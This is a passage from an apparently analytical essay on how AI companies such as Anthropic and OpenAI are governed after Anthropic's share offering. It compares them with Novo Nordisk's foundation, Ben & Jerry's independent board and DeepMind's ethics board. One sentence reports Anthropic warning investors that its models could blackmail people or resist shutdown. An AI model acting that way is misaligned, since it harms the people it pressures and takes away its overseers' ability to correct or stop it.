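Outside investors can no longer pass a proposal that needs a majority of the general vote if the founders agree to oppose it, even if every other stockholder supports it. The trust's designers had defended the earlier override as protection for stockholders in case the trustees went badly wrong. If Mowshowitz is right, the founders and staff now control that protection, and investors have to hope they would use it on investors' behalf.

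This makes the trust safer from investors who want more profit. It also means the people the trust is supposed to check can end it if enough of them agree. The first of the five questions drawn from Niebuhr is whether a check has power that the company cannot easily vote away. For Anthropic, the answer depends largely on its employees.

There are reasons to trust employees with this decision. They know far more about Anthropic's models than public investors do, and those who came for its caution might well refuse to help founders who wanted to abolish the trust for money. A formal vote is also a better procedure than the threat of mass resignation at OpenAI, because it takes time and does not put the company's survival at risk. If the ballot were secret, employees would have less reason to fear retaliation.

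OpenAI's employees sided almost unanimously with their chief executive against the board. Anthropic's employees also own stock whose price could fall if the trust delayed a product, and a popular founder could appeal to their loyalty. Trustees might avoid a dispute they expected to lose, as they might have under the old override.

Anthropic has also planned for the trust losing its share. It told investors that it wanted to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". Reuters reports that even if the share passed to someone not bound by the company's mission, the directors would still have to follow the charter's public-benefit provisions. Those provisions leave directors wide discretion. If the trust's share ceased to exist and the general vote filled every seat, the founders could elect the whole board.

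### When the founders leave

Class F ends once most of the founders have left. The board will then divide into three groups of similar size, with one group up for election each year for a three-year term. With seven directors, two groups would have two members and one would have three.

Many American companies once used staggered terms like these to discourage hostile takeovers, because a buyer who wins one election replaces only part of the board. Large companies have mostly given them up in this century under pressure from investors. Anthropic has long worried that powerful AI could fall into the wrong hands, and staggered terms would slow anyone who bought its shares to take it over.

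Staggered terms would also slow down ordinary investors. Without Class F, the Class A holders would have the whole general vote and would therefore control the three seats that the founders now fill. If one of those seats came up for election each year, investors would need three annual elections to replace all three directors, and their directors would still be a minority of the board.

The trust might not have to wait for its directors' terms to end. Stockholders of a Delaware company with staggered terms can normally remove a director early only for serious cause, but a charter can provide otherwise. If the trust keeps its present right to remove its own directors, it could replace them at any time. Mowshowitz concludes that the trust will run Anthropic once enough founders have gone. The nominating committee would probably be less of an obstacle by then, because it might have no founders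 left on it.

The trust would therefore become most powerful at a time when nobody can yet say who its trustees will be. Each generation of trustees chooses the next, and the founders would no longer be there to oppose them. This answers the worry that Anthropic's good conduct depends on Amodei and his colleagues. It also raises Niebuhr's question of who holds the check itself accountable, because a self-selecting body of five would choose most of the directors of one of the world's most valuable companies.

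The power to overrule the trust also becomes more dangerous when the founders leave. Someone has to take over their part in it, or the power lapses. If their part passes to the Class A holders, investors and employees could end the trust together, and both groups would gain from a higher share price. By then Amazon and Google may have sold many of their shares to buyers who can vote. Within a few years of the founders' leaving, the company could begin to drift toward profit, which their part in the power prevents today.

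### What Anthropic told investors about safety and money

Anthropic was unusually frank in parts of its offering documents. *Anthropic S-1* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a report in The Register that the company warned investors its models could blackmail people, resist shutdown or create "existential risks" to society. Anthropic also stated on the cover that its directors have a duty to balance profit against other interests.

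Companies list such risks partly to protect themselves from investors who might later claim they were misled. In Anthropic's case, the warnings could also help a cautious board, because investors who read them before buying shares would find it harder to complain if the company held back a dangerous model and lost revenue.

Mowshowitz was less impressed, finding that Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly and played down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety. He saw one exception to its refusal to slow down unilaterally, which was that it would accept outside evaluators working inside the company. He also reads the filing as putting recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors, at the core of the business plan. Anthropic told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it did not achieve this. Many safety researchers consider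 self-improvement the development that most needs caution, so Anthropic has given investors a commercial reason to hurry the work that a cautious board might most want to delay.

Anthropic's spending commitments add to the pressure. Zinner puts them at roughly $900 billion over many years, nearly all of it for computing power and infrastructure. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) counts $417 billion in future leases alone. About $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 2026. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was roughly $17 billion. At that rate it would take in $68 billion a year, not quite enough to cover the year's commitments even if it had no other costs.

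Anthropic is in no immediate danger of running out of money. *Post-Noise Notes on the Anthropic S-1* (Kedrosky, 2026) puts its cash and short-term investments at $131 billion at the end of June, and Zinner reports that it expected to keep about $117 billion from the share sales. Together these would pay the next year's commitments about three and a half times over. But they cover little more than a quarter of its total commitments, and the rest has to come from customers, lenders or new investors. The commitments are much harder to cut than customers' spending. Kedrosky notes that about 80% of revenue in the first half of the year came from customers who pay by usage and can cut back at any time.

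A delay of a few weeks would hardly affect these sums. But if Anthropic paused for a year or two while competitors continued, it might have to pay for data centres it could not fully use, although it could perhaps lease out some of the capacity. Even trustees without a stake in Anthropic would have to consider that a long pause might ruin the company they are supposed to guide.

Some partners without votes have contractual power over Anthropic. Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). Broadcom supplies Anthropic with computing equipment and has offered to lend it the money for the rent. Interest of 9% a year on those loans accumulates instead of falling due in cash, so the debt would double in about eight years if Anthropic left it unpaid. Suppliers also have rights over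 when Anthropic can draw on their financing and what happens if it misses a payment.

Zinner rightly cautions that these rights do not show that any supplier has used them to press the company, and such terms are common in large financing deals. But taking away a partner's vote does little to reduce its power to apply such pressure. Microsoft had no vote on OpenAI's board in 2023 either, and it still helped to reverse the board's decision.

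### Whom the structure protects

Anthropic told investors that its founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". Before the filing, The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* had reported that the extra votes would help insulate the founders from outside shareholders. This is a serious argument, because the founders understand the technology better than the trustees do, and in February 2026 they risked severe government retaliation by refusing the Pentagon's terms. Without Class F, the public offering would have let ordinary investors elect three directors and vote on every stockholder proposal, and some of those investors would surely have asked why the company was turning down customers.

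Kedrosky summed up the bargain as "Shareholders Supply Capital, Not Control", and investors did not seem to mind. The day before pricing, Anthropic planned to sell 825 million shares. It and a few existing holders ended up selling 980 million, before the banks took up their option to buy more. The size of the sale doesn't show whether buyers trusted the founders to put safety first or expected them to make a great deal of money.

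The founders are also the people a safety check would most often have to restrain. Amodei's 2% stake is worth about $30 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. He and the other founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth, which reduces their personal financial gain from a higher share price but not their gain in influence and reputation. In February they dropped the company's promise to pause training if its safety measures fell behind.

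Anthropic has pledged at least 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund, which would be worth about $75 billion. The gift could do a lot of good, but it gives its beneficiaries no say in how the company builds AI. Rijo reports that Amodei votes the shares that two charities hold. This arrangement fits Niebuhr's observation that powerful people give money much more readily than they share power.

Lichtenberg compares Anthropic's structure with those of Mark Zuckerberg's and Elon Musk's companies and, most instructively, the New York Times. Members of the Times's founding family hold a class of stock that elects about 70% of the directors, so investors cannot force the newspaper to put profit ahead of good journalism. Many people think the paper is better for it. But the family's shares don't protect people whom the newspaper treats unfairly, who have to rely on libel law or the newspaper's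 competitors.

Class F works in the same way. It removes pressure from investors on Anthropic's leaders but doesn't change their own ambitions, their fear of competitors or their bills. Only the trust has the job of looking at the company from outside, and the founders probably have more power relative to it than before the offering. Anthropic could have insulated itself from investors without this effect, for example by giving the trust all of the general vote or letting it fill its fourth seat alone.

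Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, worries about what the founders might overlook. She told the Associated Press that people in Silicon Valley live in "echo chambers" where they sincerely believe their work is good for humanity, and might not ask how anyone would measure a public benefit. She expects the test to come when the benefit becomes costly. She thinks competition from Chinese models that answer almost any question could lead Anthropic to rethink some of its restrictions. Founders with a secure majority could resist that pressure more easily than ordinary executives, but nobody outside the company could force them to resist it.

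Gadinis is more hopeful about disclosure. A listed company has to publish its finances and faces constant questions from investors and journalists, and he thinks this could be as powerful an incentive as anything in Anthropic's corporate structure. The registration statement already disclosed governance details that outsiders had requested for years. But disclosure helps most with matters that affect the share price, and a safety test that executives cut short might not affect it until something went wrong.

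Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School discussed the structure as an experiment in corporate governance on a Lawfare podcast, *Anthropic’s Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure* (Frazier, 2026). No public benefit corporation of similar size has ever been listed on a stock exchange, so there is little to compare it with. An early result may come from how the seventh seat is filled. If the trust nominates someone who has publicly disagreed with Amodei about safety and the founders' committee consents, the founders will have accepted a director whom they could not easily remove and who could cast the deciding vote against them.

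## Novo Nordisk, Ben and Jerry's and DeepMind: three other attempts

Anthropic's trust has never had an open dispute with the company, but three older arrangements have been through one. In 2025 the Danish foundation that controls Novo Nordisk, which makes the diabetes drug Ozempic and the weight-loss drug Wegovy, replaced most of the company's board after the directors had asked for a milder change. Ben & Jerry's independent directors, who looked after the ice-cream maker's social mission, fought the brand's owner for years and lost their seats. The founders of DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, asked for legal independence but never got it.

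### A quarter of the shares and three-quarters of the votes

Denmark has many industrial foundations, which hold controlling stakes in businesses. The Novo Nordisk Foundation, one of the richest in the world, controls Novo Nordisk through Novo Holdings, an investment company it wholly owns.

Novo Nordisk has two classes of shares. Investors trade the B shares in Copenhagen and New York. Novo Holdings owns all the A shares, which carry ten times as many votes as B shares of the same face value. According to Novo Nordisk's *Corporate governance*, the A shares have a total face value of about 107 million kroner and the B shares 339 million, which gives the A shares 76% of the votes. Novo Holdings also owns some B shares, which bring its total to 28% of the capital and 77% of the votes.

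That is enough to choose every shareholder-elected director, since elections need only a simple majority. But according to the governance chapter of Novo Nordisk's 2025 annual report, amending the articles of association, the Danish equivalent of a charter, normally takes two-thirds of both the votes cast and the capital represented at the meeting. The Foundation has enough votes but not enough capital, so it and the other investors usually need each other's support to change the articles.

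The Novo Nordisk Foundation's directors cannot give up control of Novo Nordisk, even to a bidder offering three times the market price. The Foundation's articles require them to stop Novo Holdings from selling its A shares in Novo Nordisk and to prevent any share issue that would end the Foundation's majority in Novo Holdings. The OpenAI Foundation, by contrast, may surrender the shares that give it control.

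Danish law strengthens this lock. Retsinformation's *Bekendtgørelse af lov om erhvervsdrivende fonde*, the official text of the country's act on business foundations, requires a founder to give up the assets irrevocably, and nobody outside the foundation may own them. The board must serve only the foundation's purpose and interests. The founder and close relatives cannot make up a majority of the board without the regulator's permission. Directors and executives of a company the foundation controls may not choose the foundation's directors, and the company's executives normally cannot chair the foundation's board.

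The regulator, the Danish Business Authority, can demand information, order a foundation's board to comply with the law or the foundation's articles, appoint investigators at the foundation's expense, and remove a director who has proved unfit. The board needs the agency's consent before taking any extraordinary step that might put the foundation's survival or its articles at risk, and the foundation's auditor must report serious breaches to the agency immediately. The agency can give orders without going to court, unlike California's attorney general in his dealings with OpenAI.

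The agency makes sure that a foundation follows its articles. It does not decide whether the company's drugs are too expensive or its factories too dirty, and a patient who thinks so has no special standing to complain about the Foundation. Novo Nordisk's minority shareholders can go to court if the Foundation uses its votes to gain an improper advantage at their expense. Employees elect four of Novo Nordisk's twelve directors, which gives them more say than they would have in most American companies.

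### What the Foundation used its votes for

Novo Nordisk's share price began falling in mid-2024 as its American rival Eli Lilly gained ground in weight-loss drugs. In May 2025 the chief executive, Lars Fruergaard Jørgensen, agreed to step down. According to the Novo Nordisk Foundation's *Lars Rebien Sørensen to join the board of directors of Novo Nordisk*, the Foundation, citing the fall in the share price, had asked for more seats on the company's board and wanted to discuss replacing him sooner. Sørensen, who chairs the Foundation and ran the company from 2000 to 2016, joined the board as an observer. In September the new chief executive, Mike Doustdar, announced he would cut about 9,000 of the company's 78,400 jobs.

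The company's directors proposed adding a few people with new skills and otherwise keeping the board as it was. The Foundation wanted a much larger change. On October 21 the chairman, Helge Lund, announced that the two sides could not agree and that the board would call a special shareholders' meeting. He gave the Foundation's "control of the majority of votes" as one of the reasons (Novo Nordisk, 2025). Lund, his deputy and the other five independent directors gave up their seats. Shareholders elected four new directors at the meeting on November 14, with Sørensen as chairman.

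Lund and his colleagues knew they would lose a vote, so they gave way without holding one. Three things made it easier for the Foundation to get its way than it was for OpenAI's board in 2023. The Foundation supported the sitting chief executive, so employees who disliked the change had no popular leader to leave with. A drug company also keeps its patents and factories when people resign. And the Foundation explained what it wanted on the day of the announcement, which OpenAI's directors never managed to do.

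Its reasons were commercial. The Novo Nordisk Foundation (2025) said Sørensen would help managers in "regaining the company's growth momentum", and it fully supported the plan that included the job cuts. Fortune (2025) described a dispute over "the pace of change". Nobody involved seems to have argued about drug safety, access to the drugs or any other public interest. An impatient investor with the same votes would probably have done much the same.

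The Foundation was acting within its purpose. The first of its four objectives is to provide a stable basis for the business and research of the companies it controls, and the other three concern medical research, hospital research on diabetes, and scientific, humanitarian and social causes. It funds those three largely from its companies' profits, so it has less to spend on them if Novo Nordisk does badly. This also gives the Foundation a reason to want high prices. In September 2024 US senators questioned Jørgensen about Ozempic, which then had a list price of $969 a month in the United States and $59 in Germany. The Foundation is not known to have pressed the company to charge less.

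The change of directors also made the board less independent. Immediately after the meeting, only two of the five shareholder-elected directors counted as independent under Danish guidelines. By 2026 the company had raised this to five of eight. Sørensen still chairs the boards of both the company and the Foundation. Novo Nordisk reports that he gave his assurance that he would look after all shareholders' interests, and he plans to stay for only two or three years. He knows the business far better than most charity directors know theirs, but if his strategy fails, the Foundation's board will have to judge its own chairman.

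### How other industrial foundations have done

Steen Thomsen, an economist at Copenhagen Business School, has studied these foundations for decades. In *Foundation Ownership at Novo Nordisk* (2016), he found that the company had outperformed Eli Lilly, the French drug maker Sanofi and the S&P 500 share index over a long period, and he linked part of this to a long commitment to diabetes care. Eli Lilly has since become worth far more than Novo Nordisk. One company's record also cannot show whether foundation ownership improves performance, because anyone selling insulin in those decades had a growing market.

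Studies of larger groups of foundation-owned companies are fairly favourable. Thomsen and Caspar Rose found in *Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance* (2004) that foundation-owned companies listed in Copenhagen were no less efficient than the other companies listed there, although many economists would expect a company to perform badly if its controlling owner cannot personally keep the profits. Thomsen and three colleagues reported in *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (2018) that Danish foundation-owned companies replaced their managers less often, borrowed less and survived longer than others.

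There is also some evidence about how foundation-owned companies behave. Børsting and Thomsen found in *Foundation Ownership, Reputation, and Labour* (2017) that these companies had better reputations, paid their employees more and kept them longer.

Henry Hansmann, a law professor at Yale, and Thomsen compared the foundations that own 113 Danish companies by "managerial distance", meaning how far each foundation kept itself apart from the business, for instance by having different people on the two boards. Companies whose foundations kept a greater distance tended to perform better. Their explanation is that distance makes a foundation's directors behave more like owners who judge the managers' results, and less like colleagues who share responsibility for them. If that is right, it counts against the heavy overlap between OpenAI's two boards and against Sørensen's two chairmanships.

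Founders chose the form, which weakens all these comparisons. A founder with no suitable heir and a thriving company may well give it to a foundation, while one whose company is struggling is more likely to sell it or close it. The survival figures are also hard to interpret, because many companies disappear when someone buys them. A foundation that may not sell its shares cannot accept a bid, so its company will tend to last longer even if it is no better run. Good pay could result from high profits rather than from who owns the company. Following the same companies before and after a foundation took control would help with some of these problems, but it would not show whether the form works outside Denmark, where a specialised regulator supervises it. American examples are rare partly because a 1969 tax law generally bars private foundations and their insiders from together holding more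 than 20% of a business.

The research also measures mostly profit, survival and employment. A foundation can do well on all three without ever having made its company give up money to benefit outsiders. The Danish evidence therefore counters investors' fear that foundation-owned companies will waste their money, but it is much less useful for judging whether these companies behave differently from others.

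### What Ben & Jerry's kept when it was sold

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded Ben & Jerry's in Vermont in 1978 and made political campaigning part of the brand. In 2000 Unilever, a British-Dutch maker of food and household goods, bought the company, which was by then publicly listed, for $326 million. The founders' side could not stop the sale, but it won a concession that Daily Journal's *When 'mission protection' meets M&A reality* (2026) calls extraordinary. The merger agreement created an independent board at Ben & Jerry's responsible for its social mission and brand integrity.

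The agreement divided power roughly as follows.

| | Independent directors | Unilever |
|---|---|---|
| Social mission and brand integrity | Primary responsibility | A minority of the board's seats |
| Budget and operations | No authority | Authority over both |
| Chief executive | A right to be consulted | Appointment and removal |
| New independent directors | Chose their own successors | No right to choose them |
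| Shares in the company | None | All of them |

The independent directors therefore lacked the means to do their job. They could decide that Ben & Jerry's should take a stand, but Unilever paid the people who would write the statement, and the chief executive who would approve it owed his position to Unilever. This mattered little for about twenty years. Ben & Jerry's campaigned on climate change, same-sex marriage and police violence, and Unilever profited from the brand's reputation for sincerity.

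In July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in the Israeli-occupied West Bank and East Jerusalem because doing so was "inconsistent with our values" (Salon (2025)). This time the brand's mission hurt its owner, Unilever. Several American states sold their investments in the company in protest, and Israel's government threatened consequences. In 2022 Unilever responded by selling the brand and trademark rights in Israel to Avi Zinger, the businessman who already made the ice cream there. Ben & Jerry's sued to stop the sale, arguing that it broke the merger agreement (Fortune (2022)). A judge refused to block it, and sales in the West Bank continued. Although the board had controlled what the brand stood for, Unilever could sell the rights because it owned the brand.

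The two sides settled late that year. According to Fortune (2024), Unilever promised $5 million for human rights and humanitarian groups that the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, would select. The money still had to go through Unilever, and the board later alleged that the company had blocked gifts to two of the groups, Jewish Voice for Peace and the Council on American-Islamic Relations.

### The purge and the court ruling

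In November 2024 Ben & Jerry's sued again, alleging that Unilever had silenced it four times when it tried to speak about the war in Gaza, and had threatened to dismantle the board and sue its members. It later added a claim that Unilever had suppressed criticism of President Trump. In March 2025 the directors accused Unilever of removing the chief executive, David Stever, because he supported their activism (Fortune (2025)). Unilever denied censoring anyone and said Stever had resigned voluntarily. Greenfield left that September after 47 years, saying the company had lost the independence it was promised. Cohen looked for investors to buy the brand back, but its owners would not sell.

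Unilever was by then separating its ice-cream business into a new company, Magnum, which began trading on its own in December 2025. ARY News' *Ben & Jerry's Foundation joins lawsuit challenging The Magnum Ice Cream Company* reports that Unilever kept 19.9% of it. The merger agreement passed to the new owner along with the brand, and the conflict got worse. Magnum applied a nine-year term limit to sitting directors, which ended the terms of three, including Mittal. By late January 2026 six of the eight directors had gone, according to Bloomberg's *Ben & Jerry’s Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026), and the two who remained, one of them the chief executive, had ties to the parent company. ConfectioneryNews' *Inside Magnum and Ben & Jerry’s legal battle* (2026) reports that the lawsuit also alleges Magnum changed the bylaws so that the board could meet without any independent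 directors.

The parent had also stopped funding the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, the brand's charity. Magnum said an audit had found serious weaknesses in the charity's financial controls and handling of conflicts of interest. In December the charity asked to join the lawsuit, and the court agreed (VermontBiz's *Ben & Jerry's Foundation wins court ruling in lawsuit against Unilever/Magnum*). Term limits and audits are harder to see as routine when an owner introduces them during a lawsuit and they remove the people suing, although both are ordinary good practice and nine years is a common term limit.

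On August 21, 2026, Judge Kevin Castel dismissed seven of the ten claims and part of an eighth, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry’s Suit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026). He did not decide whether Unilever had censored anyone. He held that under the plain meaning of the merger agreement, neither the independent directors nor the charity could sue on the company's behalf, even over the appointment and removal of directors. DairyReporter's *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry’s claims against Unilever* (2026) quotes his view that the board's powers were "limited and outlined exhaustively". He admitted that the provisions giving the board authority were "in tension" with those limiting its power to sue.

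Ben & Jerry's itself could presumably sue over a breach of promises made to it, but the people who run it answer to Magnum and will not take their own parent company to court. The drafters in 2000 gave the directors a mission to protect but left the owner in control of most of the legal claims that could protect it.

The case is not over, and the directors may still challenge the new eligibility rules. If they win, some of them might return, but they would still have no authority over the budget or the chief executive. The directors may also sue in their own names over payments they say Unilever missed: $2.5 million to Ben & Jerry's and $2 million to support Palestinian almond farmers. Mittal has brought a separate defamation suit in San Francisco.

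Unilever had a reasonable case. It owned all the shares and bore the losses from the boycott, and nobody had elected the directors who imposed it. People who agree with the board about Gaza might object to a self-selecting board that used someone else's company to campaign for a cause they disliked. BakeryandSnacks' *Ben & Jerry’s and Unilever’s court battle enters a decisive phase* (2026) reports Unilever's defence that it acted within the original agreement throughout, and the August ruling suggests Unilever may never have to prove much of this.

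The board deserves credit on the last of the five questions, whether anyone has used the check when it was costly, because it took an expensive stand in 2021 and kept to it. Few of the bodies that oversee AI companies have done anything comparable. But the board failed on the first question, because the power it used belonged to someone else.

### DeepMind's ethics board

DeepMind's founders, Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, had a stronger bargaining position when they sold to Google in January 2014 for a reported £400 million. Facebook had also been interested, and almost all of the laboratory's value lay in a few dozen researchers who could have gone elsewhere. The founders used this position to ask for safeguards, and Google agreed to set up an ethics board. Time later reported that DeepMind's leaders had also obtained a promise that nobody would use their technology for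 military purposes or surveillance.

Google never said who sat on the ethics board. According to 9to5Google's summary of a profile in The Economist's magazine 1843, a separate agreement from the time of the sale prevented Google from taking control of DeepMind's technology unilaterally and gave the ethics board the final say over any AGI the laboratory built. On paper, this resembled the OpenAI board's right to decide when AGI had arrived. But neither Google nor DeepMind published the agreement, so outsiders could not tell how the ethics board would reach a decision or what would happen if Google ignored it.

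DeepMind's founders evidently wanted a firmer arrangement than the one they had, because they spent years negotiating for it. Singh (2021), in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?*, summarises a Wall Street Journal report on the talks. DeepMind's leaders had proposed several structures, including a partial spin-off and a legal form that nonprofit groups use. According to people familiar with the plans, they argued that a single company should not control AI as powerful as they hoped to build. Google ended the talks in April 2021. Instead, an ethics board made up mostly of Google executives would review DeepMind's work.

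Google's reason was money. *DeepMind and Google Brain are merging*, a 2023 forum post, quotes a report that Google told DeepMind its plan made no sense given how much Google had spent on DeepMind. DeepMind lost about £477 million in 2019, and its accounts for that year show that Google's parent, Alphabet, had written off £1.1 billion of its debt. Most of DeepMind's income came from other parts of Alphabet. An independent DeepMind would have needed Google to keep paying for research and computing power that Google no longer controlled, or a new backer, who would have wanted something in return. OpenAI had turned to a new backer two years earlier.

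Google's refusal is understandable, because its directors owed duties to Alphabet's stockholders and the proposal asked them to give away one of its most promising assets. If the founders made a mistake, it was accepting a promise in 2014 when they might have kept a share with special voting rights. Google might have responded by walking away or paying much less. But seven years later, Google owned all the shares, funded DeepMind and employed its founders. The founders could perhaps have sued over the agreement, but no such suit is known, and no outsider could have brought one.

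The founders could still have resigned and taken colleagues with them, the threat that defeated OpenAI's board. They do not seem to have tried this together. Hassabis stayed, and many of his researchers were there because Google could give them more computing power than almost anyone else.

In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory, and put Hassabis in charge of both. The next year, Time reported, nearly 200 of the merged laboratory's staff signed a letter asking Google to end its contracts with military organisations. They also wanted a new body to keep the technology out of military hands, which suggests that the old arrangements were not doing so. In February 2025 Google dropped a public pledge, made in 2018, not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that broke international norms. Hassabis and another executive signed the explanation, arguing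 that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments should work together on national security. Hassabis may well have believed this, but Niebuhr would have noted how closely the belief had come to match his employer's interests.

Hassabis stepped down as chief executive in August 2026 to concentrate on science. His successor, Koray Kavukcuoglu, promised that the mission would not change, but described his focus as Google's main AI product and said that the laboratory must work with "absolute intention and velocity" (Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026)). In Fortune's *Google's DeepMind is having an identity crisis* (2026), several engineers said they feared the firewall between DeepMind and Google was breaking down. A Google spokesperson disputed this and said that the laboratory keeps its autonomy in research. Google may intend to preserve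 that autonomy, but it can end it without anyone's permission.

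## What the cases have in common and where they differ

None of the checks described so far does well on all five questions drawn from Niebuhr. The table briefly answers each question for every check except OpenAI's profit cap, which was a rule with no power to act.

| Check | Power of its own | Independence | Knowledge in time | Accountability | Costly use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charity, 2019–2025 | Partly: could dismiss the chief executive but not make staff stay | Partly: some directors had no equity, others were executives | No: relied on the executives it had to judge | Weak: only attorneys general could intervene | Yes: dismissed Altman, then took him back |
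| OpenAI Foundation, since October 2025 | Yes: appoints the company's directors and can halt releases | Weak: most of its directors also sit on the company's board | Partly: shared directors see the accounts, but it has no known monitoring staff | Partly: two attorneys general supervise it | Unclear: asked for two delays of unknown length |
| Attorneys general over OpenAI | Yes: could sue, with most leverage before the 2025 deal | Mostly: no shares, but California wants the jobs | Weak: meet managers but cannot inspect tests | Yes: to voters and courts | Yes: kept the charity in control with $20 billion at stake |
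| Public benefit status at xAI | No: permits restraint without compelling it | No: one founder dominated the company | No: xAI never delivered a benefit report | Weak: only to stockholders | No: xAI gave up the status after 14 months |
| Anthropic's trust | Partly: fills three of seven board seats alone | Partly: trustees own no stake, but one left to join the company | Partly: may ask for information, which the company supplies | Weak: trustees choose their successors | None known |
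| Novo Nordisk Foundation | Yes: 77% of the votes | Partly: lives on the company's profits and shares its chairman | Yes: its chairman once ran the company | Partly: to a regulator that enforces its articles | Yes, but for commercial reasons |
| Ben & Jerry's independent directors | No: the owner held the budget and the brand | Yes, until the owner changed the rules | Mostly: could see which statements the owner blocked | Weak: chose their own successors | Yes: the 2021 decision on the West Bank |
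| DeepMind's ethics board | Doubtful: rested on an unpublished agreement | No: Google executives filled most of the later version | Unknown | Only to Google, as far as outsiders know | None known |

The bodies most eager to serve the public have usually lacked power over the company, and the most powerful bodies have seldom used their power for that purpose. This is partly because power normally comes with shares, which give their holder a reason to want profit. The Novo Nordisk Foundation has always had both the power and the financial interest. The OpenAI Foundation moved closer to that position in 2025, when a single deal gave it firmer legal rights and a 26% stake.

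The attorneys general are the main exception, because their power comes from the state and they own no part of OpenAI. But they know much less about the company than its directors do. The two Foundation directors who only observe the company's board meetings come closest to having both independence and knowledge.

The founders of Ben & Jerry's and DeepMind had the most leverage before they sold their companies, in 2000 and 2014 respectively, and the attorneys general had the most before OpenAI restructured. Once the other side had what it wanted, they found it very hard to get anything they had not put in writing. Anthropic's trust has never had that kind of leverage, because the company needs the trustees' consent for very little.

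Eight cases are too few to establish a rule. Most are well known because of a dispute, so companies where a similar check worked without one are probably missing.

### A buyer who would drop the mission

Economists have a simpler explanation than Niebuhr's for why social missions fade. In *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, Hart and Zingales (2017) answer Milton Friedman, who thought companies should make money and leave good works to their owners. They agree with Friedman about charity, since stockholders can give away their own dividends. But they think he is wrong when profit and harm come from the same activity. A Walmart stockholder who worries about mass shootings might do more good by stopping the chain from selling high-capacity magazines than by spending the dividends from those sales on gun control.

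They call the slide toward profit "amoral drift" and give an example of how it can happen even when most stockholders would oppose it. Suppose a company earns $100 if it keeps its mission. If it drops the mission, it earns $150 but does $60 of harm to outsiders, which leaves society $10 worse off.

Each stockholder cares somewhat about harm to others, but only when he feels responsible for it. Voting to keep the mission means giving up $50 of profit to prevent $60 of harm, so a stockholder will do it if he counts a dollar of harm to strangers as at least 83 cents of his own money (50 divided by 60). Suppose most stockholders meet this demanding standard.

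The company is then worth $100. A buyer who cares only about money offers to buy any shares at a price that values the company at $120. He adds that if he gets more than half, he will force out the remaining stockholders at a price that values it at $110. Someone who owns 1% now has these choices:

| | The bid succeeds | The bid fails |
|---|---|---|
| Sells | $1.20 | $1.20, and can buy the stake back for $1.00 |
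| Refuses | $1.10 | Keeps a stake worth $1.00 |

Selling pays better either way. The stockholder also knows that his 1% stake will almost certainly not decide the outcome, so he hardly feels responsible for it. Nearly everyone sells, including people who would have voted against the buyer. The stockholders gain $20, the buyer gains $30, and outsiders lose $60.

Nobody has the same incentive to buy a company and give it a mission as to buy one and remove its mission. A rich idealist would have to pay at least $150 for a business that would be worth $100 once it had a mission, and every idealist would prefer someone else to take the loss. Companies therefore drift away from missions more often than toward them.

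ProMarket points out that the result assumes stockholders judge an action by its consequences. A stockholder who followed Kant and asked what would happen if everybody sold might refuse the offer. Hart and Zingales also accept that American law has made this kind of bid much harder. Delaware courts dislike offers that threaten a much lower second price, and common takeover defences in effect force a buyer to win a vote. Hart and Zingales think drift survives partly because directors wrongly believe the law requires them to maximise profit.

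Their paper lists most of the defences that AI companies later adopted: staggered terms for directors, shares with extra votes, a mission in the charter, a board that chooses its own successors, and a foundation with a large block of shares. They doubted that courts would enforce a mission statement, and they warned that an entrenched board can protect incompetent managers. They preferred to let stockholders vote on policy, since people who would sell their shares to a buyer might still vote against the buyer's plans. None of the companies in the table relies on this remedy. It would work only if enough stockholders cared about outsiders, and Anthropic's founders evidently preferred not to depend on that.

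A takeover bid of this kind explains little about the AI cases. Musk bid for the assets of OpenAI's charity, but its directors refused him. The board that dismissed Altman had to reinstate him, even though investors could not vote it out.

### Pressure from staff and suppliers

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, adapts the theory to companies like these and argues that OpenAI and Anthropic guarded against the wrong people. They took power from stockholders but gave large claims on future profit to employees and suppliers of computing power, whom the chapter calls "superstakeholders". Stockholders who dislike a decision can sell their shares, but engineers or a cloud supplier can bring the company to a halt.

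Employees on a fixed salary usually have reason to prefer caution because they gain little if a gamble succeeds and may lose their jobs if it fails. Start-ups pay in equity mainly because they have little cash, and equity gives employees a share of the gains. AI engineers also have less to fear from failure because other companies are eager to hire them. The need for scarce talent and computers therefore creates a group with a motive to resist a cautious board and the means to defeat it.

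This account fits OpenAI's crisis well and explains why the directors' freedom from stockholders did not save them. The chapter even suggests this freedom may have hurt them, because directors with no ties to investors or daily operations could not sense how staff and Microsoft would react. But its account of what happened is admittedly speculative, and the staff's near-unanimous letter does not show whether equity was the reason they signed.

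The chapter considers several ways to pay people without giving them this motive. A company could grant employees more shares if it met safety targets and fewer if it had accidents. But someone would have to measure safety, and a board that was itself drifting from the company's mission could set easy targets. In other industries, according to research the chapter cites, executives nearly always meet the social targets in their pay plans. These awards also typically run for three years, while some dangers from AI might take much longer to appear. The chapter suggests that an outside body like Anthropic's trust would be the most trustworthy judge.

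Another option is to borrow from people who care about the mission and use the money to pay staff in cash. Under one proposal, lenders accept low interest but receive shares if the company abandons its mission. The new shares would dilute everyone else's holdings, so employees and investors would lose money by pressing for the change. Finding enough lenders would be difficult, because AI companies need hundreds of billions of dollars and few people with that much to lend would accept a poor return.

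Anthropic is no longer a cash-poor start-up, so it could probably replace some of its employees' equity with salary. It might lose people to rivals that still offered shares, but those who stayed would have less reason to oppose a costly delay.

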